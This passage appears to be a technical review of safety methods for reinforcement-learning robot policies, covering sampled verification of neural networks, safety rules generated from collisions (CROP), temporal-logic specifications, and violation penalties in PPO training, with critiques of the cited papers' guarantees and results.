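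The sampled range of a unit always lies inside its true range. Some inputs may therefore push the unit outside the sampled range, where the lines can be on the wrong side of the ReLU and the bound can fail. The paper proves two guarantees about this.

The weaker guarantee is that, with probability at least ψ over the random draws, the final bound holds on at least a share R of the region. The permitted failures must be divided among all the hidden units, so with 64 units, R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, the formula gives about 560,000 samples per unit. If the bound on the safe action's lead is then positive, we can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of the region is safe. But plain sampling supports the same conclusion at the same confidence after 4,603 inputs without a violation, so the linear relaxation adds nothing to the guarantee in this form.

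The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. It widens each sampled range by a margin from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest observations. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the lowest and second-lowest values seen at a unit, the new lower limit is

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ( (1 − p)^(−a) − 1 ),

where p is the permitted chance of error and a describes how the values thin out towards the minimum. A wide gap between the two lowest values suggests that the true minimum may lie well below both, so the margin grows with the gap. The upper limit works the same way. For a network with h units, the final bound then holds everywhere in the region with probability at least 1 − 2hp.

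This probability depends on the extreme values following a particular limiting distribution, an assumption that plain sampling does not need. The method also has to estimate *a* from the same sample. On the two-input network, Marzari and colleagues applied the margins directly to the output and got an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. They use this example to argue for keeping the linear relaxation, which widens the bounds further. With both steps, the bounds were −34.91 and 24.3, which contain the true range.

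The factor h in the formula is also easy to overlook. In one test on image classifiers with layers of 1,024 units, the paper sets p to 0.01 and describes the result as 99% confidence. With 1,000 units, 1 − 2hp would be −19, which guarantees nothing about the network as a whole. Reaching 99% confidence for the whole network would require p = 0.000005, which would make the margin much larger, since it grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. The paper's later comparisons state an overall confidence of 99%.

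The practical results are better than this might suggest. On a classifier small enough for an exact solver, the PT-LiRPA bounds contained the true range of all ten outputs and were tighter than those of α-CROWN. On 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN gave the same verdicts with and without the sampled limits. On two sets of image problems with 96 properties in total, α,β-CROWN alone left eight undecided. With PT-LiRPA it declared all eight safe, and the total time fell from 2,983 seconds to 834. Those eight verdicts matter most, but this comparison cannot confirm them because there is no exact answer to check them against.

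### Mapping where the policy fails

A violation value gives the size of the problem but not its location. Enumeration methods return a list of boxes that together cover most of the safe inputs or most of the unsafe ones.

ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced, follows the same branch-and-bound scheme as ProVe but samples each piece instead of computing bounds for it. It draws 3,500 inputs from a piece. If all of them are safe it labels the piece safe, and if all of them are unsafe it labels the piece unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the piece in half and repeats, down to a minimum side length.

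The check guarantees, with 99.9% probability over all the draws in the run, that no more than 0.5% of any box it labels safe is actually unsafe. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 draws all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 such boxes, the chance of missing the unsafe part in at least one is well under 0.1%. The statistician Samuel Wilks published this result in 1942, and it needs no assumption about the network.

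A second part of the theorem guarantees that the boxes cover most of the safe inputs, but only if the share 1 − R that may be wrong (0.5% here) is smaller than the volume of the smallest permitted box. This condition fails for policies with many inputs. With thirteen inputs, the smallest box would need sides of at least two thirds of the full range, so ε-ProVe could not cut the region even once.

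Measured coverage is much better than that. On a test network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. For a robot navigation policy with 22 inputs, it returned 545 boxes covering 64.72% of the region in about a minute. Estimating the safe share from a million plain samples took 0.6 seconds and gave 67.59%, so ε-ProVe spent nearly all of that minute locating the safe inputs.

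ε-ProVe can produce thousands of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, designed RF-ProVe to return fewer and larger ones. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the policy on them and trains many shallow decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the region into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those whose training samples all have the output it is looking for. It then draws n new inputs from each box and discards the box if even one has the wrong output, with

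n = ln δ / ln R.

For δ = 0.001 and R = 99.5%, n is 1,379. The new draws matter because a tree can easily produce a box that looks pure only by chance. In experiments by Marzari and colleagues, this test reduced the wrongly included share from 3.54% to 0.3% in a spacecraft landing task and from 3.43% to 0.3% in an aircraft formation task.

The 99.9% applies to one test of one box. A box that is less than 99.5% pure has under a 0.1% chance of passing, but this does not mean that 99.9% of the boxes that pass are pure enough. If the trees produce 10,000 bad boxes, up to ten could be expected to pass. Keeping the chance that any of the 10,000 passes below 0.1% would take about 3,200 samples per box. RF-ProVe also skips the test for any box that already holds n training samples. The formula does not strictly apply to those boxes, because the tree set their edges using the same samples.

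The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares both methods with PREMAP, whose boxes contain no errors because it uses sound bounds. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that the boxes contain, and error is the share of the boxes that lies outside that region. The box counts come from the RF-ProVe paper.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s | 15 |
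| | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s | 122 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s | 15 |
| Pole balancing | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s | 66 |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s | 72 |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s | 22 |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s | 97 |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s | 440 |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s | 42 |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s | 1,002 |
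| | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s | 4,929 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s | 136 |

The target was 90% coverage in the two aircraft tasks and 75% in the other two. In the formation task, only RF-ProVe reached the target; ε-ProVe had memory problems at 85%. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on pole balancing and landing, but it needed several times as many boxes.

The errors stay within the guaranteed 0.5%, and in a map of unsafe inputs they are fairly harmless because they mark a few safe inputs as dangerous. Missing coverage is more serious because, at 75% coverage, the map omits a quarter of the unsafe region, and neither method guarantees that inputs outside the boxes are safe. In a map of safe inputs, such as the one ε-ProVe produced for the navigation policy, errors are the more serious problem because they label unsafe inputs as safe, while gaps only make the map cautious.

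On the three control tasks, the sampling methods took between 2 and 260 seconds to produce the maps. That is fast enough to run a few times during training, but an algorithm that checks the policy at every step still has to use the plain estimate.

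## Where do the safety properties come from?

Computed bounds and random samples both check a policy against an existing rule. If the rule leaves out a hazard, even a perfect proof will not cover that hazard. Most researchers write the rules by hand, while some generate them from the agent's accidents.

### Writing rules by hand

To write the wall rule for the robot, a designer has to know which laser points forward, which action moves the robot forward, and how close an obstacle can get before the robot can no longer avoid it. That distance is 0.05 for this robot, but it depends on top speed, so it would be larger for a faster robot.

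Small changes to the robot can change the rules. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) gives collision rules for the same model of robot, but with seven lasers set 30 degrees apart and only three actions: drive forward, turn left and turn right. This robot turned on the spot, so turning could not cause a collision, and all three rules forbid driving forward. One applies when an obstacle is straight ahead. The other two apply when an obstacle is detected 30 degrees to the left or right, because the robot's body would hit it. Marchesini and colleagues used a different set of actions and also forbade turning towards a nearby obstacle.

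Rules can also conflict. When obstacles are close in front and on both sides, the three rules of Marchesini and colleagues together forbid forward, left and right. If the robot had only those three actions, no policy could obey all the rules. Amir and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only situations where at least one direction is free.

The designer also has to decide how tightly to restrict the inputs. The wall rule described earlier restricts only the front laser. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a version that restricts all five of a robot's lasers: the front one to [0, 0.05], its two neighbours to [0.03, 0.08] and the outer two to [0.95, 1]. This describes one scene, with an obstacle ahead and open space on both sides. A rule restricting only the front reading to [0, 0.05] would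 cover 5% of all combinations of readings, while the detailed rule covers about one in 3.2 million. The broad rule covers far more hazards, but it also includes combinations that no real arena would produce.

Marchesini and colleagues found that training with boxes that allowed any goal position produced better policies than training with boxes that had the same small width for every input. Even the small boxes worked better than a plain penalty for collisions.

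Researchers still write rules this way. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) lists five laser rules for an indoor robot, with a threshold of 0.2 metres, and ten rules about position and heading for an outdoor one. Writing such rules is much harder for some machines. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli give the example of a four-legged robot with many joints, where it is not obvious which combinations of joint readings are dangerous.

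### What hand-written rules miss

Marchesini and colleagues counted how many rules applied to each unsafe state the robot encountered during training. With only the hand-written rules, the average was below one, so some unsafe states must have matched no rule. In those states, the violation value gave the agent no information.

To fix this, they added a rule after each unsafe event that bans the action the agent had just taken within a fixed-size box around the state. For a simulated drone, they wrote no rules by hand and used only these generated ones, with boxes of size 0.05. Because the drone's actions are continuous, each rule forbids actions close to the one that caused the unsafe event.

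### How CROP builds a rule from a collision

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli developed this idea into Collection and Refinement of Online Properties (CROP), which stores generated properties and merges those that describe similar situations.

Suppose a robot with five lasers drives forward into an obstacle, and its readings just before the collision were 0.80, 0.90, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.70. CROP takes the state before the collision and the action the robot chose there. For each reading x, it builds the interval [x − ε, x], where ε is a small starting width, here 0.05. The new property forbids driving forward anywhere in the resulting box. The intervals extend only downwards, which for a laser means towards nearer obstacles. Marzari explains in his thesis that this excludes situations that may be impossible. But CROP also applies the same formula to the goal's heading, where a lower number is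 no more dangerous than a higher one.

Later in the episode the robot drives forward into something else, after readings of 0.90, 0.75, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.30. CROP now has to decide whether the two properties describe the same kind of hazard. It treats them as different if, for at least one input, both of these conditions hold:

- at least one of the two intervals lies inside a preset danger interval, which is [0, 0.09] in the paper's example;
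- the gap between the two intervals is larger than a threshold, which the experiments set to 0.1.

If no input meets both conditions, CROP merges the boxes by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each input.

| Laser | First box | Second box | Gap | Merged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
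| 3 (front) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.70 |

Only lasers 3 and 4 have intervals inside the danger interval, and the two properties' intervals overlap at both, so the properties count as similar. The 0.35 gap at laser 5 does not matter because neither reading there is dangerous. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli print the merged box as their own illustration. In another of their examples, the first laser's reading lies between 0.95 and 1 in one box and between 0.04 and 0.09 in the other. That gap is 0.86, so CROP keeps the properties separate.

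The published pseudocode does not quite match these examples. It compares a new property only with stored boxes that already contain the new state. Two boxes that share a state overlap on every input, so every gap would be zero and the similarity rule would never separate any properties. As written, the pseudocode would also never store a first property, because it adds new properties only while looping over stored ones. The working version presumably compares each new property with all the stored properties for the same action.

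The sampled check then runs on the stored properties, and the training algorithm uses the result as a penalty. At the start of each episode, CROP empties the store, which would otherwise keep growing. After that, what the agent learned from a collision remains only in the network's weights.

### CROP against hand-written rules

Marzari's thesis uses the same learning algorithm to compare three sources of properties in an arena with fixed obstacles: CROP, a set of 15 hand-written rules, and hand-written rules plus one generated at each collision. CROP ended with the most goals reached and the fewest collisions, though the thesis shows this only as curves. The third version didn't store or merge properties, but it did include the hand-written rules, so we can't tell from this comparison whether CROP gained from merging or from leaving those rules out. Nobody tested CROP together with hand-written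 rules, which would be the natural choice for an engineer who already has some.

In their 2023 paper, Marzari and colleagues report a comparison with five hand-written rules. After training, they used formal verification to measure how often each policy broke those same five rules, and they also ran the policies in an arena not used in training. The violation figures in the table are sums over the five rules.

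| Source of the penalty | Violations, fixed obstacles | Violations, moving obstacles | Goals reached, new arena | Collisions, new arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74% | 1.66% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Five hand-written rules | 1.89% | 1.83% | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Collisions only | 2.58% | 2.17% | 8.4 | 2.4 |

The CROP policies satisfied the hand-written rules about as well as the policies trained on those rules. They did slightly better on obstacles ahead and diagonally ahead, and slightly worse on obstacles to the left and right, but most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Similar performance is a good result for CROP because its training never used the hand-written rules.

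The figure of 84.9 collisions is harder to interpret, and it seems unwise to draw strong conclusions from it. It would mean that five sensible rules made the robot collide far more often in a new arena than having no rules did, whereas Marchesini and colleagues found that a penalty based on properties reduced collisions in a similar arena. The robot can drive through these obstacles, so the number might come from a few runs in which it got stuck inside one. Marzari's thesis repeats the results for the other methods but omits this one.

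Both works also report that more properties applied to each unsafe state under CROP than under the hand-written rules, and that this number tended to rise during training. This shows that CROP found situations the designers had not described. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because a CROP property starts as a tiny box, while a single hand-written rule can cover a much larger region.

### The price of learning from accidents

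CROP cannot describe a hazard until the agent has run into it. Marzari gives this as the reason CROP reduced collisions more slowly than the competing methods early in training. CROP makes better use of each collision than constrained algorithms do, because a single collision produces a rule for a whole region. But it again makes training depend on accidents, a dependence that hand-written rules were meant to reduce.

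CROP also works best when the agent can continue after a collision. In the navigation experiments, the robot drove through obstacles, so one episode could produce many properties. If a collision ended the episode, the store would never hold more than one property before CROP emptied it, so there would be nothing to merge.

The outer limits of a merged box enclose many states that neither collision came near. In the example above, the merged box has about 90 times the combined volume of the two original boxes. This is probably harmless here, since the front reading never exceeds 0.06 and driving forward is a bad idea throughout the box. But suppose the robot twice clips the corner of an obstacle that sits between two beams, so that no reading falls in the danger interval. The similarity rule then provides no reason to keep the two properties separate, however different the scenes were. The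 merged box could include a lot of open floor, and the agent would receive a penalty for driving across it.

CROP therefore still needs someone to choose the danger interval by hand. This is easy for laser readings, where a small value always means a nearby obstacle, but much harder for the joint angles of a walking robot.

Each generated property also rules out only one action, the last one before the collision. If the robot was moving too fast to stop, the mistake came several steps earlier. If it was standing still when a moving obstacle hit it, CROP would produce a rule against standing still. In a tight corner, several actions may be unsafe, but one collision reveals only one of them. Marchesini and colleagues kept their hand-written rules partly for this reason.

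Some researchers generate safety rules without relying on accidents. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from existing algorithms that do the same job as the neural network, in areas such as managing computer network traffic. *AutoSpec* (2024) learns them from data. The first approach needs a trustworthy algorithm, and a rule derived from it could repeat its mistakes.

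### Rules about more than one step

Some failures arise only from a sequence of actions. Amir and colleagues found robots that alternated endlessly between right and left turns. Neither turn is unsafe on its own, so no rule that forbids a particular action in a particular region can exclude the loop.

A specification of such behaviour has to refer to time. A reach-and-avoid goal, for example, requires the agent to reach region A eventually and never enter region B. Linear temporal logic builds more complicated requirements from the words "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

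Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits, as in "stay at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle for the next ten seconds". It also gives each run a score. Here the score is the robot's closest distance to an obstacle minus 0.2 metres, so a closest distance of 0.25 metres scores 0.05 and one of 0.1 metres scores −0.1. Like the violation value, the score shows how badly a policy failed, which a training algorithm can use, but it describes one run rather than a whole region of inputs.

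These specifications require more knowledge of the environment. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey points out that a verifier can check a single-step rule without any model of the world, because the rule concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Proving a reach-and-avoid goal requires a set of starting states, the locations of A and B, and either the equations of motion or reliable limits on them. This information isn't available for a robot without a map, since its next laser readings depend on walls it has not detected yet. Amir and colleagues therefore checked their robot for endless loops instead of trying to prove that it reaches its target. A right turn followed by a left turn brings the robot back to the same readings, so they could describe that loop without a map.

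Temporal logic also needs a labelling function, which determines whether statements such as "the robot is in the conference room" are true in each state. The agent usually needs memory too, because the right action in the corridor depends on which office the robot visited last. The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose internal state records progress through the task, and give the policy that state as an extra input. The agent can then learn by trial and error from the labels, without equations of motion. A proof still needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and combining that model with the automaton can make the model exponentially larger.

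Even training has a theoretical limit. For all but the simplest formulas in linear temporal logic, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any finite number of interactions, according to a 2022 result by Yang and colleagues that Manganaris and colleagues cite. Suppose a robot must always avoid crashing, and one action causes a crash once in a billion steps. A robot that repeats the action forever will almost certainly crash eventually, but a million trials will probably show no difference between that action and a perfectly safe one. Practical methods weaken the goal, for instance by setting a time limit or giving later steps less weight.

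Learning such rules from experience has the same difficulty. A collision is a definite event that CROP can build a box around, but no finite recording can show that a robot would never have returned to its charging station.

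## How does a sampled estimate steer reinforcement learning?

The sampled check gives a number between 0 and 1 in about 0.06 seconds. Marchesini and colleagues turn it into a training signal by subtracting it from the reward. The agent then maximises

J(π) = E( Σ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − v̂ₜ ) ),

where v̂ₜ is the estimated violation value of the safety properties that apply at step t, or zero if none applies. This subtraction is the violation penalty. In the 2023 robot study, a property applies whenever the robot's state lies inside its precondition region. A later version takes its properties from CROP, the method that builds rules from accidents, and there the penalty comes with a collision.

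### One update of PPO

Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. PPO converts the policy network's scores into probabilities, and the agent draws each action at random from them, so it keeps trying alternatives. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward still to come from each state. After the agent has collected a batch of experience, PPO works out an advantage for every action it took, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. In its simplest form this is

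A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's prediction, s is the state and s′ is the next one.

Suppose the robot is close to an obstacle, and the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.1. The robot drives forward into the obstacle, which it can pass through, and gets 0.02 closer to the goal. After the small deduction for each step, the reward is 0.01. The critic predicts 0.50 both before and after the move, and γ is 0.99. Without any safety signal, the advantage is

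0.01 + 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.005,

so PPO would make driving forward slightly more likely.

Now the program draws 10,000 inputs from the precondition region and finds that "forward" has the highest score on 7,000 of them. It subtracts 0.70 from the reward, and the advantage becomes −0.695. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ)·A ),

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. At the start ρ is 1 and the expression equals −0.695. Lowering the probability of "forward" from 0.6 to 0.48 brings ρ down to 0.8 and the expression up to −0.556. Beyond that point the expression stays flat, so this piece of experience stops pushing. The agent then collects a new batch with the new policy.

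Clipping is meant to limit how far one update moves the action's probability, however large the penalty. The size of the penalty determines how much this action affects the weights relative to the thousands of other actions in the batch.

### A fixed cost and a learned limit

One alternative is to subtract 1 at every collision. Another is the learned limit on the average cost, which raises and lowers the penalty's weight λ during training. The table applies each signal to the collision above, both early in training and late, when the policy breaks the rule on only 2% of the region. The learned limit's weights of 0.5 and 0 are illustrative, and the critic's predictions stay the same for simplicity.

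| Signal | Subtracted early | Advantage early | Subtracted late | Advantage late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Violation penalty | 0.70 | −0.695 | 0.02 | −0.015 |
| Fixed cost | 1 | −0.995 | 1 | −0.995 |
| Learned limit | 0.50 | −0.495 | 0 | 0.005 |

The violation penalty shrinks as the policy improves, so it can become too small to matter. A smaller penalty seems sensible for rare mistakes in a region that the policy mostly handles well. But if a shortcut through an obstacle were worth 0.05 in reward, a violation value of 2% would no longer deter the robot from taking it. A learned limit has a similar weakness because it removes the penalty once the average cost is acceptable.

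A violation value never exceeds 1, so the penalty for a single collision is never larger than the fixed cost, and harsher punishment of each collision cannot explain any safety improvement from the violation penalty. A milder penalty probably doesn't explain it either, because Marzari reports that fixed costs below 1 led to more unsafe behaviour. The 2023 version also applies the penalty near obstacles before the robot hits anything, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. In the CROP version, any benefit would have to come from how the penalty varies between situations and over time. Subtracting a constant in the same states would help separate these explanations, but the main comparisons do not include that test.

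Marchesini and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a penalty to a constraint. The first is that a penalty doesn't rule out any policies, so the best policy for the original reward may remain the best. They concede that this does not hold for navigation, where the safe route around an obstacle differs from the fastest one. It is also an odd advantage for a safety signal, which is usually meant to change which policy is best. The second, more practical reason is that a penalty does not need the extra network that constrained methods train to predict future cost. That prediction is difficult because the cost depends on a policy that keeps changing. However, with a penalty, the ordinary critic has to predict the penalised reward, which is difficult for the same reason.

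### What the penalty can change

It is tempting to think that the agent learns from all 10,000 sampled inputs, but PPO uses them only to compute one number. The formula for the objective shows what this leaves out. The violation value depends on the policy's weights, so the full gradient of J has two parts:

∇J = E( Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ) − E( Σ γᵗ · ∇v̂ₜ ),

where Gₜ is the penalised reward from step t onwards, discounted from the start of the episode. The first part makes actions more or less likely according to what followed them. The second would change the weights so that the policy stops choosing the forbidden action on the sampled inputs. PPO treats every reward as a fixed number, so it follows only the first part.

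Differentiating the count would not bring back the second part. If "forward" has the highest score on 7,000 inputs, a tiny change to the weights almost always leaves the count at exactly 7,000, so its derivative is zero. The average probability of the forbidden action over the region is smoother and has a useful derivative. Marzari's thesis defines the penalty as this average, but his algorithm counts how often the action has the highest score. The two can differ a lot. If "forward" has a probability of 0.4 everywhere and each turn has 0.3, the average is 0.4, but the counted fraction is 1 because "forward" has the highest score on every input.

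This reading fits the description by Marchesini and colleagues, who list as an advantage that their estimate works "without requiring additional gradient steps". The sampled inputs therefore affect how strongly the agent avoids what it did, but PPO does not train on them directly. The policy may still improve on them, because updating the network for one state usually changes its output for similar states. The objective does not guarantee that the improvement extends to the whole precondition region.

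The 2023 version also computes the penalty from the current state and the policy, without using the action the agent takes. If the violation value is 0.7, the robot loses 0.7 whether it drives forward or turns. A well-trained critic predicts this loss and cancels it out, so the penalty gives no direct reason to prefer one action over another in that state. It discourages the earlier actions that led to the state and any action that keeps the robot there. Near a wall this gives the right result, because turning usually takes the robot out of the penalized region and driving forward does not. But the agent can also reduce its penalties by avoiding walls altogether, without ever learning what to do beside one.

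In the CROP version the penalty follows a collision, so it does count directly against the action that caused it.

### The same state with a different penalty

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. This is the Markov assumption, and the violation penalty breaks it. If the robot drives into the same obstacle from the same position, it may lose 0.70 early in training and 0.02 later, because the policy has changed. The correct output for the critic can therefore differ even when its input is identical.

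CROP adds a second source of variation. It starts each episode with an empty store of properties, so the penalty for a collision can depend on which collisions came earlier in that episode.

Marzari tested a fix that adds information about the policy to the state. Including all the network's weights would make the input far too large, so he added the policy's output, which describes its action probabilities, and the current training step. Foerster and colleagues introduced this kind of addition, called a fingerprint, in 2017 for training several agents at once. Within a single run, the training step is enough to identify the policy, so the critic can in principle learn that the same collision is penalized less later in training. But the fingerprint does not include CROP's current list of properties, so it doesn't fully restore the Markov assumption.

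In the arena with fixed obstacles, the version with the fingerprint learned more slowly and had not caught up by the end of training. Marzari explains that networks learn faster from smaller inputs, and suggests that this version might eventually reach the same level. The training step is also an awkward input because it keeps taking values the network has never seen.

The original problem may also be fairly mild for PPO. PPO collects each batch with a single policy and discards the batch after the update, so the penalties within a batch are consistent with one another, apart from CROP's changing properties. Only the critic retains outdated expectations. The problem could be worse for algorithms that reuse old experience, since the stored penalties would describe earlier policies. Marchesini and colleagues tried the penalty with one such algorithm, a dueling double deep Q-network, and found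 that PPO performed better in arenas where a collision ends the episode. They do not say whether outdated penalties contributed to this.

### The navigation experiments of 2023

Marchesini and colleagues trained the simulated robot in four arenas. The obstacles were fixed or moving, and either ended the episode on contact or let the robot pass through. They compared plain PPO, PPO with a fixed cost of 1, PPO with the violation penalty, and Lagrangian PPO (LPPO), which learns the weight of the cost. They ran each method ten times independently.

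In the arenas with passable obstacles, plain PPO reached the most goals but also had the most collisions. LPPO usually stayed within its cost limit but reached few goals, and with moving obstacles it did not learn to navigate effectively. The violation penalty did as well as or better than the fixed cost on both goals and collisions.

They then tested the best policy from each run in a larger arena that none of the policies had seen, with both fixed and moving obstacles. Policies trained with the violation penalty averaged 17.9 collisions, 30% fewer than the 25.5 with the fixed cost, and reached more goals (7.7 against 6.4). LPPO averaged 18.2 collisions but reached only 2.5 goals, which is more than seven collisions per goal, compared with 2.3 for the violation penalty.

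The method also gave the best balance of reward and cost on the simulated drone, which used only generated rules. This suggests the method does not depend on the robot's particular rules, although one more simulated task is limited evidence.

### The extended study

Marzari and colleagues published a longer study in September 2025, and Marzari's February 2026 thesis gives the details. The robot now had 22 laser readings instead of 11, and CROP supplied the properties. The study again used ten runs per method and added two baselines. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and learns the weight. Penalized PPO (P3O) scales its penalty by how far the estimated cost exceeds a limit.

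The table shows the results in the unseen arena for both studies.

| Method | Goals, 2023 | Collisions, 2023 | Goals, extended study | Collisions, extended study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | – | – |
| Fixed cost of 1 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| LPPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| RCPO | – | – | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| P3O | – | – | 6.3 | 2.3 |

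The violation penalty has the best averages in the extended study, but its lead over the fixed cost is small. The spreads are 0.8 and 1.5 for goals and 0.9 and 0.5 for collisions. If these are standard deviations over the ten runs, the difference of 0.4 goals is smaller than its standard error of about 0.54. The difference of 0.6 collisions is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be chance. In the 2023 robot study, the difference in collisions was about 2.9 standard errors. The extended study's figures for these two methods are the same ones Marzari and colleagues published when they introduced CROP, so they aren't a separate confirmation.

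With the fixed cost, collisions fell from 25.5 in the first study to 2.4 in the second. The extra lasers may explain part of this. The violation penalty reduced collisions by 30% in the first study and 25% in the second, but the second reduction amounts to less than one collision.

The advantage over the constrained methods is clearer, though it lies mostly in the number of goals. LPPO and RCPO reached about half as many goals as the violation penalty, with only slightly more collisions. Marzari found that the robot trained with LPPO sometimes stood still, which kept the cost low but made no progress toward the goal. The researchers had set LPPO's limit to the average cost of the fixed-cost method. This is a reasonable way to make the comparison fair, but it meant that LPPO's training gave no incentive to become safer than that method.

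The thesis also reports much larger numbers that are easy to misread. With fixed obstacles, the violation penalty ended training with a violation value about 4.5 percentage points below that of the fixed cost, which the thesis describes as "1350 fewer collisions on average". That figure is 4.5% of 10,000 samples for each of three properties. It means 1350 fewer sampled inputs on which the policy would choose the forbidden action, and the robot did not actually collide with anything on those inputs. Each method's violation value also comes from the properties that CROP collected during that method's own training, so the policies were not all evaluated on the same properties.

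Training took up to 30% longer than with plain PPO. According to Marzari, the constrained methods had a similar overhead because of their extra value networks.

Marzari also compared the methods on three standard simulated control tasks, again with ten runs each, and the violation penalty gave the best trade-off between reward and cost. On a real Turtlebot3, the LPPO policy tended to take the shortest path when the way ahead looked clear, and often hit the corners of obstacles. The policy trained with the violation penalty took a longer route around them. These trials showed selected difficult situations, without collision rates.

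### Restarting where the policy failed

A dangerous region determines the size of the violation penalty, but the agent may seldom return to that region. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, ε-retrain, that starts some episodes in regions where the agent previously broke a behavioural preference, such as avoiding collisions or staying below a speed limit. The training algorithm then learns directly from what happens when the agent acts there.

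As in CROP, the program draws a small box around the state just before each violation and merges similar boxes. Here two boxes count as similar if their lower and upper limits differ by no more than a threshold on every input. The resulting boxes are the retrain areas. At the start of each episode, the program chooses the starting state from the mixture

(1 − ε) · ρ + ε · ρ̄,

where ρ is the usual uniform distribution over all states and ρ̄ is the distribution over the retrain areas. With ε = 0.7, for example, about seven episodes in ten begin in a retrain area, once there is at least one.

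The value of ε starts at 1 and falls steadily to a minimum. The researchers tried minimums of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.5 worked best. In a run of one million steps, their chosen settings would lower ε to 0.75 after 375,000 steps and to 0.5 after 750,000, then hold it there. This fits poorly with their theoretical argument, in which ε should shrink to zero so that the agent does not get stuck on an unrepresentative set of starting states.

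During training, the method subtracts a small fixed penalty of 0.1 for each violation and does not use the violation value. The unconstrained methods in the comparison subtract the same penalty.

#### The improvement guarantee

The researchers prove that ε-retrain keeps a guarantee from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. Write J_mix for the expected total reward when episodes start from the mixture, π for the current policy and π′ for the new one. The guarantee is

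J_mix(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · D, with C = 4kγ / (1 − γ)².

L(π′) estimates the new policy's total reward using the states that the current policy visits. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the state where they differ most, and k is the largest absolute value of the advantage. If the policy does not change, D is zero and the right-hand side equals the current total reward. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore earn a higher total reward, so a series of such updates can never lower it, a property called monotonic improvement.

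Restarting in retrain areas can tighten the bound slightly, because k becomes (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the largest advantage reachable from those areas and is no greater than k. (The paper's final statement prints 1 − γ² in place of (1 − γ)², but its own derivation gives the latter.)

The guarantee applies to total reward from the mixture of starting states, not to total reward in normal use. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an update raises total reward by 0.2 in episodes that begin in retrain areas but lowers it by 0.1 in ordinary episodes. Total reward over the mixture rises by 0.05, so the guarantee holds even though the agent has become worse at its normal task. The theorem covers only reward, so it does not guarantee fewer violations.

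In practice, the bound is far too loose to guarantee much about a single update. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times k. The experiments used a target of 0.01 for the average difference between policies. Even if D were that small and k were 1, the bound would subtract 396, while a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The proof is therefore best read as showing that mixed starting states do not damage TRPO's theory, and the argument for using the method depends on the experiments.

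#### What the experiments found

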